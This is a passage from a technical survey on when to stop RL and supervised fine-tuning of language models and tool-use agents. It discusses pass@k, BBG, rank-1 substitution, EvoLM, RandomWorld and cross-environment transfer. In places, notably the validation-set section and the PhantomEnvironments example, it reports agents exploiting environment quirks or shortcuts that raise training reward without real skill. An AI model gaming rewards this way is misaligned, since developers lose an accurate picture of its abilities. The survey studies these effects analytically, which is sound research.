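| W-RF, epoch 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| W-RF, epoch 10 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| W-RF, epoch 20 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

On all three benchmarks, the best W-RF checkpoint is epoch 20 by pass@1 and epoch 5 by pass@256, so changing the measure would move the stopping point by 15 epochs. Pass@1 rose by 2 to 3 points after epoch 5, which shows that not every algorithm plateaus early, as the other run did. This result fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' claim that current schedules are too long even for pass@1.

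BBG weights each problem by how much pass@k would rise if the model got slightly better at it. The slope of the pass@k formula gives that value:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Since the true p is unknown, BBG averages this slope over all values of p, weighting each by how well it fits the eight observed results. With k = 256, a problem with no successes would get about 33 times the weight of a problem with one success. Chen and colleagues used k = 16 in their runs, which reduces the ratio to about 3. Problems with two or three successes get a little weight, and the method skips any problem with four or more successes.

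GRPO could not learn from the most heavily weighted problems, because when all eight rollouts fail, each gets an advantage of zero. BBG gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean. This makes the wrong answers less likely and shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs, including correct answers it rarely samples.

BBG matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all three benchmarks in the table, and on a fourth, the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition. Its first-attempt accuracy was lower than that of plain GRPO, which reached 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench. BBG also beat the epoch-5 checkpoint of W-RF by about 1 to 2 points of pass@1, but it used four times as many updates, and the model still had to attempt the problems that BBG then skipped. Each method was run only once, so gains that small might not replicate.

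The results also show that a validation set similar to the training data can understate losses on other problems. In the comparison with plain REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, pass@256 ended 4.2 points below the original model on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training problems, but 9.8 points below on OlympiadBench and 8.5 points below on MinervaMath. The original model could already solve 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, many of them easily, so there were fewer borderline problems to lose.

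### A higher training reward with little to show for it

Training reward can also overstate progress while test accuracy is still respectable. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared ordinary GRPO with a version that repeatedly discards most of what the model has learned. They used two single-answer tasks, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics problems.

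A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and training changes each matrix slightly. A standard calculation called the singular value decomposition breaks any such change into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Each pattern is a matrix of rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 1.

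Every ten updates, Ye and colleagues took each weight matrix's change from the original model and kept only that change's largest rank-1 component. They scaled this component up to match the size of the full change, added it to the original weights, and continued training from there. They call this periodic rank-1 substitution.

Ordinary GRPO reached a clearly higher training reward with both models, but its test accuracy was only marginally different. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded patterns mainly helped the model score on its training data, which they call implicit reward overfitting. It is implicit because test accuracy doesn't fall, so the overfitting can't be seen on the test curve.

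The experiment doesn't establish that the model memorised its training problems. Memorisation cannot explain a gap that opens during the first pass. Each update in these runs covered 32 problems, so one pass over 7,500 problems takes more than 230 updates. Another possibility is that each substitution disrupts the model and the following updates partly repair it. That would lower the average training reward even if the ordinary run didn't overfit.

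The discarded patterns were also useful. Models trained with the substitution scored much worse on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. Ye and colleagues then applied the extraction once to several models that others had already trained. In one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the SafetyBench score fell from 77.4 to 73.2, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52.9 to 49.6. Ye and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for training. Some of the damage may come from enlarging the one remaining pattern, which was originally a small part of the change. Either way, a developer who validated only on arithmetic would have missed the damage, because the two models' arithmetic scores were nearly equal.

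### How many passes are too many

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 small language models from scratch to see how each stage of training affects the next. For reinforcement learning, it took a 1-billion-parameter model that already had some supervised training in mathematics and trained separate copies with PPO on 100,000 further problems for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs. The in-distribution tests were mathematics problems, and the out-of-distribution tests covered code, logic, tables and common-sense questions. All the tests required single answers.

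Accuracy rose and then flattened at about the same point on both kinds of test. The paper's summary gives that point as 4–8 epochs, or 50,000–100,000 examples when the number of problems varied instead. The detailed results give 8–16 epochs, or 150,000–200,000 examples. Gains may have become slight at the smaller numbers and ended at the larger ones. But pass@16 fell sharply after 4 epochs, so a developer who cared about repeated attempts would have stopped several epochs earlier, as in Chen and colleagues' W-RF run.

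In the same project's supervised training, in-distribution accuracy kept rising until about epoch 8, while out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at 2–4 epochs and then declined. Selecting a model by its accuracy on a mathematics validation set would have yielded one whose out-of-distribution accuracy was already falling, though the same method would have done little harm under reinforcement learning.

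A stopping rule stated in epochs transfers poorly from one run to another because the number of updates per epoch can differ greatly. Five epochs in Chen and colleagues' run took about 35 updates. With Qi and colleagues' batches of 1,024 problems, 4–8 epochs took about 390–780 updates.

More epochs also mean more training in total, which makes it hard to tell whether repetition itself does harm. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) separates the two by holding the total amount of training on mathematics fixed and varying the number of distinct problems, so a model with fewer problems sees each one more often. The final test loss was about the same whether the model saw each problem once or up to 25 times, but the model clearly overfit at 100 times.

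If that result carries over, repetition probably isn't the cause of a plateau after five epochs, and new problems of the same kind and difficulty would not raise accuracy much. The result doesn't cover harder problems or different kinds of problems.

### A collapse that was not overfitting

In the *EvoLM* runs that varied the number of problems, performance dropped drastically at 350,000 and 400,000 examples because the models had learned to write much longer answers near the end of training. Many answers exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong even if the reasoning is good. This drop can look like overfitting because performance got much worse with more training.

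Overfitting gets worse with repetition, but this collapse came in the runs with the most distinct problems. The run that made 32 passes over 100,000 problems had at least as many updates as those runs and did not collapse. Qi and colleagues found that several passes over a moderate set of problems usually gave better results than the same amount of training spread over a larger set.

Going back to a checkpoint from before the decline would deal with both failures, but the next step depends on which one occurred. Fresh problems can help a model that has overfitted, but they would not help one whose answers no longer fit in the window. That model needs a larger window or a reward that discourages excessive length. A developer can tell the two failures apart by plotting the average length of answers and the share that hit the limit. This check is at least as important for an agent, whose rollout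 may contain dozens of tool results as well as its own writing.

### Agents that improved while validation loss rose

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained agents on two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). They used supervised learning, in which the agents imitated successful demonstrations and received no reward for their own attempts. In ALFWorld, the agents trained on tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. The held-out "hard" tasks required heating an object, cooling one, or placing two, which the agents had not practised.

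Llama-3.1-8B was trained for 50 epochs, and checkpoints were tested about every five epochs. In ALFWorld, validation loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the demonstrator's actions, usually reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. Task success often kept improving long after that, both on new instances of familiar tasks and on the hard tasks. ScienceWorld showed the same pattern, and some of the best checkpoints came near epoch 50. A patience window on validation loss would have ended these runs very early in training.

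Loss can rise while success improves because the loss depends on how confident the model is, while the choices of an agent that always takes its most likely action depend only on which action ranks first. Suppose the model faces ten decisions. At an early checkpoint, it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.6 at eight of them and 0.4 at the other two, where it ranks another action first. Its average loss, the mean of −ln p, is 0.59. Later, it gives the demonstrator's action 0.99 at nine decisions and 0.001 at the tenth. It now agrees with the demonstrator nine times instead of eight, but its loss has risen to 0.70 because of one confident disagreement. That disagreement may not be a mistake, since opening the left cabinet first can work as well as opening the right cabinet first.

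Other work also finds that validation loss is a poor guide to ability. In *EvoLM*, validation perplexity, which is computed from the loss, had almost no correlation with accuracy across models that had gone through supervised or reinforcement learning. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that in pre-training on repeated text, too, ability usually starts to decline long after validation loss starts to rise.

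The advice to keep training has limits. Success rates dropped sharply at some late checkpoints. The ALFWorld test had only 61 hard tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. With that much noise, the best of ten or so checkpoints will look better than it is. The findings also conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, whose supervised models got worse on out-of-distribution tests after 2–4 epochs. One likely reason is that the hard chores use the same simulated homes and commands as the easy ones, while moving from mathematics to common-sense questions is a much bigger change.

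Longer training was also less effective on the hard tasks than teaching the model to use stored demonstrations. In their main comparison, Ferraz and colleagues trained for a fixed 10 epochs in ALFWorld, after which one 8-billion-parameter model solved 72 of 73 easy tasks but only 21 of 61 hard ones. When they trained the same model to consult stored demonstrations, and gave it demonstrations of the hard task types at test time, it solved 71 of the easy tasks and 54 of the hard ones. On a validation set of only easy tasks, the much weaker agent would therefore have scored slightly higher.

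Reinforcement learning for agents avoids part of this problem because developers normally score checkpoints by task completion rather than loss. They still have to choose which tasks to use and how many attempts to allow, and either choice can move the stopping point by many epochs.

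## RandomWorld and tool-use tasks built from trajectory skeletons

RandomWorld is a program that generates tools and tasks for training tool-using agents. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) trained two models on its tasks, each once with supervised learning and once with GRPO. They used early stopping only for the supervised runs. They tested the agents on new RandomWorld tasks and on two benchmarks from other research groups. On one of those benchmarks, the agent with the highest RandomWorld score answered about a third as many questions as the same model had before training.

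### Writing the solution before the question

RandomWorld first builds a trajectory skeleton, a sequence of tool calls linked by their inputs and outputs, and then writes a request that the sequence would answer. Every task therefore comes with a known solution of known length. Most generators of tool-use tasks work in the opposite order, starting with a request written by a language model and then working out which tool calls would fulfil it.

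The links depend on 73 hand-written data types. An ordinary programming language treats a film title and a month as the same kind of text, but RandomWorld gives each its own type, and does the same for prices, hotel ratings and so on. Some types are subtypes of others, so an actor's name can go wherever a tool accepts a person's name. To build a skeleton, the program follows these steps:

1. Sample the types of the values that the user will supply, such as a company name and a date. These form the initial pool.
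2. Sample a length ℓ between a preset minimum and maximum.
3. Pick a tool whose inputs can all come from the pool, and add its output types to the pool. Repeat until the skeleton has ℓ calls. The output of the last call is the answer that the agent must return.
4. Remove every call that does not feed the answer, either directly or through other calls.
5. If the skeleton is now too short, add new calls and trim again, until all ℓ calls contribute.

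The fourth step works backwards from the end. Let U(f) be 1 for a useful call and 0 for a useless one. The last call has U = 1, and for every earlier call

$$U(f_i) = 1 \iff f_i \text{ supplies an input to some later } f_k \text{ with } U(f_k) = 1$$

Suppose the user supplies a company name and a date, and ℓ is 3. The program might draw a tool that finds the company's stock ticker, one that finds its headquarters, and one that returns a stock's price on a given date. The price is the answer, and it depends on the ticker but not the headquarters, so the program removes the headquarters call and draws another. If the new call adds the price to itself, all three calls contribute to the answer and the skeleton is finished. If it instead looks up the headquarters again, the headquarters becomes the answer and the other two calls are useless, so the program must trim and refill again.

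RandomWorld fills in values only after it has built the trajectory skeleton. Its generated tools have no real data behind them, so each returns a random value of the right type. RandomWorld stores that value so that the same input gives the same output for the rest of the task. GPT-4o then writes the instruction. Its prompt contains placeholders instead of the intermediate results, so the instruction can't reveal them.

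Some instructions are too vague to follow, so GPT-4o also attempts each task, and RandomWorld discards any that it fails. For this check, GPT-4o gets only the tools it needs, listed in the order of use. The agent in training must pick the right tools from a list that includes irrelevant ones and work out their order itself.

### An eight-call task

One example task in Sullivan and colleagues' paper starts from a single user value, the word "Afghan". The agent must find a city known for Afghan food, get the year of a recent tweet from that city, find the weekday corresponding to that year, and find a recipe that matches the weekday. It must then look up the recipe's rating and subtract the year from it.

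| Call | Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a city known for a cuisine | Afghan | Madison |
| 2 | Find a recent tweet from a city | Madison | 4811550653611 |
| 3 | Get a tweet's date and time | 4811550653611 | 10:05 2/8/2041 |
| 4 | Extract the year | 10:05 2/8/2041 | 2011 |
| 5 | Convert a number to a weekday | 2011 | Friday |
| 6 | Suggest a recipe for a weekday | Friday | Cinnamon Rolls |
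| 7 | Get a recipe's rating | Cinnamon Rolls | 2.4 |
| 8 | Subtract | 2.4 and 2011 | −2008.6 |

The skeleton branches because the year from the fourth call feeds both the fifth and the eighth. The agent has to keep track of the year while it handles weekdays and recipes. The task list includes sixteen tools, eight of which are irrelevant.

The fourth call also returns the wrong year. The tweet dates from 2041, but the year-extraction tool returns 2011 because it picks a year at random. An agent that reads the year directly from the timestamp will probably fail the task. RandomWorld thus trains agents to trust a tool even when its output contradicts what they can see. *Agent World Model* (2026), which presents a rival generator, criticizes a group of earlier generators, including RandomWorld, for weak guarantees of consistent state, among other shortcomings.

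### One method stopped early, the other did not

Sullivan and colleagues generated 12,000 training tasks with skeletons of two to eight calls. The tasks drew on 556 tools, of which 550 were generated and six were hand-written calculator functions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The supervised variants learned to imitate solutions that RandomWorld generated from the skeletons. Early stopping ended their training when performance on a held-out validation set failed to improve, after four epochs for Llama and six for Qwen. The GRPO variants trained for one fixed epoch without early stopping. They made eight attempts at each task, and the reward depended on whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one.

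Sullivan and colleagues do not report the size of the validation set, the patience, or whether the validation measure was loss or success rate. Loss and success rate can give very different stopping points, as they did for the household-chore agents that Ferraz and colleagues trained.

The in-distribution test has 276 tasks built from 75 tools that weren't used in training, so an agent can't pass it by remembering particular tools. But the test tasks have the same types, range of lengths and style of instruction as the training tasks, and the validation tasks presumably do too.

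One outside benchmark, *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), consists of questions that a model can answer only by consulting sources such as flight records or a restaurant database. Its 800 easy questions mostly require one piece of information, and its 730 hard ones require comparisons or calculations over several. The other, *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), has 1,861 tasks in which the output of one call becomes the input of another. The agent writes the whole sequence of calls without seeing any results, and its win rate is the share of sequences that produce the right answer.

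| Model | RandomWorld test | ToolQA-Easy | ToolQA-Hard | NESTFUL win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.483 | 0.236 | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.721 | 0.251 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| Llama, supervised | 0.855 | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| Qwen, before training | 0.109 | 0.258 | 0.011 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.536 | 0.243 | 0.063 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.714 | 0.307 | 0.019 | 0.32 |

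The NESTFUL scores of the untrained models come from Basu and colleagues, so small differences from those rows may reflect a different test set-up.

A developer who trained both Llama agents and chose the one that does better in-distribution would keep the supervised agent, which leads by 13.4 percentage points, about four standard errors. But that agent answers only 69 of the 800 easy ToolQA questions, far fewer than the 189 the model answered before training or the 201 the GRPO agent answers.

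With Qwen, the same choice gives a better result on the easy questions, where the supervised agent answers 246 and the GRPO agent 194, but a worse result on the hard questions, where the supervised agent answers 14 and the GRPO agent 46. So even for one model, the in-distribution winner can do better on one outside test and worse on another.

Early stopping detects when an agent stops improving on the validation tasks, and the Llama agent did very well on tasks of that kind. These results therefore don't show that the rule failed at its purpose, but it provided no information about performance on ToolQA.

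### What might have happened to Llama

The supervised Llama agent may have overfit to RandomWorld's format. Its training examples were bare sequences of calls between special markers, but the ToolQA evaluation used ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of format and content. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multi-turn tool use and tested it on unfamiliar tools, once in the training format and once in a new one.

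| Training | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Supervised | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 24.75 |

After supervised training, the model scored zero when the format changed. The GRPO model's training had collapsed, so the model produced malformed calls in the familiar format, but in the new format it did nearly as well as the untrained model. A developer who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would have concluded that the GRPO model had lost its ability to use tools.

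Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, likewise trace much of the apparent weakness of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to training on fixed instruction templates, and find that varied prompts restore generalisation to new ones. But format can't fully explain the RandomWorld results, because Qwen was fine-tuned on the same kind of solutions for six epochs and improved on ToolQA-Easy. Sullivan and colleagues don't report how many of Llama's ToolQA calls were malformed, which would show how much of its decline was due to format.

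Another possibility is that Llama trained for too long. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. OOD accuracy peaked early in supervised training and then declined, while in-distribution loss kept falling and in-distribution accuracy kept rising. Early stopping on either in-distribution measure would have missed the OOD peak.

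Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a public set of worked reasoning examples. Between the checkpoint that did best on OOD tests and the end of supervised training, the model's average on mathematics tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5, while its average on six general benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1. Reinforcement learning then brought the general-benchmark average back up to 54.6. Because they picked the earlier checkpoint for its high OOD score, that score is probably a little inflated.

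Llama's training might equally have been stopped too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, find that performance in other domains can fall at first and then recover with longer supervised training, so results from a short run can understate how well the model generalises. Llama's fourth epoch could have come after a peak or during a temporary dip. Finding out would require testing the intermediate checkpoints on ToolQA.

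### Why this does not settle which method is better

The Llama rows are consistent with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", but the Qwen rows partly contradict it. The two methods also differed in much more than the training signal. The supervised agents had one solution per task and saw it four to six times, while the GRPO agents made eight attempts of their own at each task, or 96,000 in all. The supervised learning rate was ten times as high. Any of these differences could affect how well the skills carry over.

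Supervised training can generalize as well as reinforcement learning when it has enough data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem gave a smaller gain. When they matched the number of correct solutions that the GRPO run had produced, about 39,000, the supervised model came close. When they matched the total number of attempts, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it caught up.

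Hou and colleagues also found that solutions from a reinforcement-trained version of the same model carried over better than solutions from a stronger model. RandomWorld's solutions came from a program and contained no reasoning, so they may have been unusually poor training data for supervised learning. However, Hou and colleagues studied single-answer problems without tools, so their result may not apply directly.

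Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) provide the most relevant comparison for tool use in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public datasets of tool calls. They tested each model on held-out examples from all three datasets and counted an answer as correct if it matched every reference call. Supervised training gave the best result in 15 of the 18 cases where a model was tested on the one dataset it had trained on. In the other 54 cases, which include models trained on a mixture of the three datasets, GRPO was best in 29 and supervised training in 19, but GRPO's average advantage over supervised training was under one percentage point. Without the models trained on the mixture, it was about 1.4 points.

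That average is small, but the individual differences are very large in both directions. The table shows two cases from the study, with percent accuracy on the training dataset and on xLAM, one of the other two datasets.

| Model and training dataset | Training | Same dataset | xLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Glaive | None | 42.5 | 68.1 |
| | Supervised | 45.9 | 43.5 |
| | GRPO | 45.6 | 72.8 |
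| Qwen3-4B, ToolACE | None | 28.1 | 76.6 |
| | Supervised | 30.4 | 75.5 |
| | GRPO | 25.5 | 41.4 |

In the first case, the two methods differ by three examples out of a thousand on the training dataset and by 29 points on xLAM. A developer could not have used an in-distribution validation set of practical size to decide which model to keep. In the second case, GRPO was the method that hurt performance outside the training data. Either method can make an agent much worse at such tasks, and the only reliable way to detect this is to test the agent on them.

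### Four times as many tasks

Sullivan and colleagues also trained Qwen with GRPO on smaller datasets. In one run they kept all the tools but only a quarter of the tasks. In another they kept a quarter of the tools and generated 12,000 new tasks from those, and in a third they reduced both the tools and the tasks.

| Tools | Tasks | RandomWorld test | ToolQA-Easy | ToolQA-Hard | NESTFUL win rate |
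|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.109 | 0.258 | 0.011 | 0.28 |
| All | All | 0.536 | 0.243 | 0.063 | 0.30 |
| All | A quarter | 0.348 | 0.250 | 0.056 | 0.29 |
| A quarter | All | 0.529 | 0.231 | 0.073 | 0.30 |
| A quarter | A quarter | 0.297 | 0.246 | 0.059 | 0.29 |

The RandomWorld paper concludes that downstream performance scales with the size of the tool inventory and the number of tasks. The number of tasks clearly matters on RandomWorld's own test, where accuracy fell from 0.536 to 0.348, or about 4.5 standard errors, with a quarter of the tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred examples, but this drop is large enough that it would still be clear with somewhat wider error bars.

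With 12,000 training tasks, the number of tools had no measurable effect. The scores, 0.536 and 0.529, differ by two test tasks out of 276. With few training tasks, the model trained with more tools solved 14 more test tasks. Sullivan and colleagues take this to mean that tools matter more when tasks are scarce, but the 14-task difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

Scores on the two outside benchmarks hardly changed when training used all the tools but only a quarter of the tasks. Compared with the full run, this run did slightly better on ToolQA-Easy, and its win rate on NESTFUL was 0.01 lower, which is about one standard error.

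The differences on ToolQA-Hard look larger in relative terms. The agent with a quarter of the tools scored 0.073, which Sullivan and colleagues describe as a 15% improvement on the full run's 0.063. They suggest that training on many tools may not help on a benchmark that has only twelve. But the scores correspond to 53 and 46 questions out of 730, a difference of seven. If the two scores had independent errors, the standard error of their difference would be

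$$\sqrt{\frac{0.073 \times 0.927}{730} + \frac{0.063 \times 0.937}{730}} \approx 0.013$$

so the difference of 0.010 is less than one standard error.

This calculation ignores that both agents answered the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. That error is 0.009 here, so the gap is still only about one standard error. The largest gap among the four trained agents is 12 questions, or 1.8 standard errors by this rule. Because it is the largest of six comparisons, it is weak evidence of a real difference.

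ToolQA's 730 hard questions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Zhuang and colleagues made them by filling different values into 62 templates. An agent that learns to answer one template's questions may gain a dozen correct answers, so a gap of seven questions could come from a single template.

The larger differences on ToolQA-Hard are harder to dismiss. With Qwen, the GRPO agent answered 46 questions correctly, the supervised agent 14 and the untrained model 8. The 32-question gap between the GRPO and supervised agents is more than four standard errors if the questions are independent, but it is less than three average templates' worth of questions, so its true size is uncertain. The corresponding Llama counts, 11, 17 and 14, are too close to distinguish.

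Training on RandomWorld therefore probably helped Qwen with hard ToolQA questions, but the gain did not grow with the number of tasks. With 3,000 tasks, the agent answered 41 questions. Another 9,000 tasks raised the RandomWorld score by 19 points but added five ToolQA answers, which is well within the noise. A developer watching the RandomWorld score during such a run would have had good reason to continue, even though the outside scores had stopped improving.

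The comparison is only a rough substitute for a learning curve, because each dataset had its own run. It also can't separate the effect of more distinct tasks from the effect of more training. Each run used the same settings, including one epoch, so a quarter of the tasks meant a quarter of the updates. Training for four epochs on the smaller dataset would test whether the agent needed new tasks or just more practice. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, repetition worked about as well as new problems, so more practice might have been enough here too.

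Sullivan and colleagues explain the flat scores by saying that they did not expect a marked effect on NESTFUL, which is not fully in-distribution, and that the full run had made Qwen slightly worse at ToolQA-Easy. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the claim because they imply that more RandomWorld data may help only on tasks that resemble RandomWorld. The experiment also stops at 12,000 tasks, so it doesn't show what a larger dataset would do.

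An agent can improve at RandomWorld in ways that would be useless elsewhere. One printed task starts from October and asks for a Starbucks product to go with a seasonal dish, given when tourists visit a certain city and how long its days are. To get the right answer, the agent has to pass the number of daylight hours to a tool that expects a range of calories, though the instruction does not mention calories. GPT-4o could pass this task because it saw the tools in the right order, but the agent has to guess that RandomWorld connects tools whenever their types match. Practice would make the agent better at such guesses and so raise its score on any test from the same generator.

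### Longer skeletons as a curriculum

A developer can make RandomWorld harder by raising the settings for minimum and maximum skeleton length. Sullivan and colleagues suggest using these settings for curriculum learning, in which the difficulty of training tasks changes as the agent improves. They also propose that the agent train until it has mastered its current tasks, take over GPT-4o's job of checking the instructions of harder tasks, train on the tasks that pass, and repeat. They tested neither idea, and every run used skeletons of two to eight calls throughout training.

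The proposed procedure addresses a weakness of RandomWorld, which discards any task that GPT-4o fails, even if the instruction is fine and the task is just difficult. It may therefore discard its hardest tasks. If the agent checks the tasks with the same help that GPT-4o received, the tasks that pass are ones it can solve when given the right tools in order. Those would often be just beyond what it can do alone. However, a small model would reject many good tasks at first because it is worse at solving them than GPT-4o.

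Waiting for mastery could also be inefficient, because by then few groups of rollouts still contain both successes and failures. An agent might therefore do better to move on earlier.

Skeleton length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, too. Another printed task asks for the negative of a product's average review rating. The three calls in its skeleton look up the rating (3.1), add it to itself to get 6.2, and subtract 6.2 from 3.1. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent could look up the rating and write −3.1 after a single call. Longer skeletons usually give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but a curriculum that counts calls would rank this task as harder than one with two unavoidable lookups. A better measure would count only the calls whose results the agent can't work out itself.

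The idea that longer skeletons would help in RandomWorld is still a hypothesis. The best hint is that Qwen improved on ToolQA-Hard, where questions require several pieces of information, but not on ToolQA-Easy. Practice at linking calls could produce that pattern, but so could many other features of the training, and Llama showed no clear gain on either set. One could test the hypothesis by training some agents on skeletons of two to four calls and others on skeletons of up to eight, with the same number of tasks and updates, and comparing them on ToolQA-Hard. A third group that moved from short skeletons to long ones would show whether the order matters. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a later generator that also lets developers control length and difficulty. It reports gains on several tool-use benchmarks from training on generated tasks, but these overall gains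 don't isolate the effect of length.

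## Agents moved to environments they were not trained in

An agent's score on new RandomWorld tasks predicted its ToolQA score poorly, probably for a reason that applies to most validation sets. A typical validation set contains new tasks but keeps the training environment's tools, error messages, request templates and grader. If an agent exploits a quirk in any of these, its validation accuracy rises along with its training reward. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats held-out tasks from the training environment only as a check that the training pipeline works.

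In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" Training in these worlds carried over well to real search benchmarks. On FRAMES, a set of hard questions about Wikipedia articles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 16.2 to 35.4. But when the training questions also described people by their attributes, the agents learned to paste the question into the search engine, where a rare attribute brought up the right article. This shortcut should work just as well in a newly generated fictional world, so it would raise validation accuracy there. Training on such questions hurt performance on real benchmarks, where an agent has to break questions into steps.

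### Five environments, one at a time

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of such transfer. The test used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: WebShop (buying products on a simulated website), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (finding and handling objects in a grid of rooms). Scores are averages over eight attempts at each test task.

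Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard, based on how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model performed. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, almost as high as training on the hard tasks themselves (81.4). The agent evidently needed to learn how WebShop works more than it needed practice with hard requests. They also report that training on easy tasks before hard ones gave the best results in most cases, but by overall score this order came first in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

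Moving to a new environment was much harder. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after training in each environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
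| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, this model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model's averages were 50.7 and 3.3. The smaller model also had the largest single gain, from 13.2 to 91.8 in ALFWorld.

Across both models, scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 28 of 40 cases. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, since the test sets contain only 90 to 400 tasks. The two largest changes, both in WebShop, are too big to be noise. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained agent searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score by 18.3 points, to about a third of its original value. The BabyAI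 score rose from 67.0 to 88.8 over the same run, so anyone choosing between the untrained and trained models by their accuracy on BabyAI validation tasks would have picked the trained one.

### Why BabyAI transferred badly

Xi and colleagues blame BabyAI's interface, which, unlike those of the other four environments, lists the currently possible actions at every turn, such as going to a particular ball or opening a particular door. They argue that the agent came to rely on this list, became worse at long-horizon reasoning, and could no longer choose valid actions without it.

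They did not train an agent without the list, and some of their results fit the explanation poorly. The smaller model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The pattern reversed in ALFWorld, where the smaller model fell from 13.2 to 4.5 and the larger one improved slightly. If reliance on the list were the main cause, it should have hurt both models in both environments.

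Two students in a Stanford reinforcement-learning course tested the explanation directly. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI twice, once with the full list at every turn and once with only fixed examples of how to write an action. They then tested both agents in BabyAI, with and without the list, and in ALFWorld.

| Model | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
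| Untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| Trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
| Trained with examples only | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

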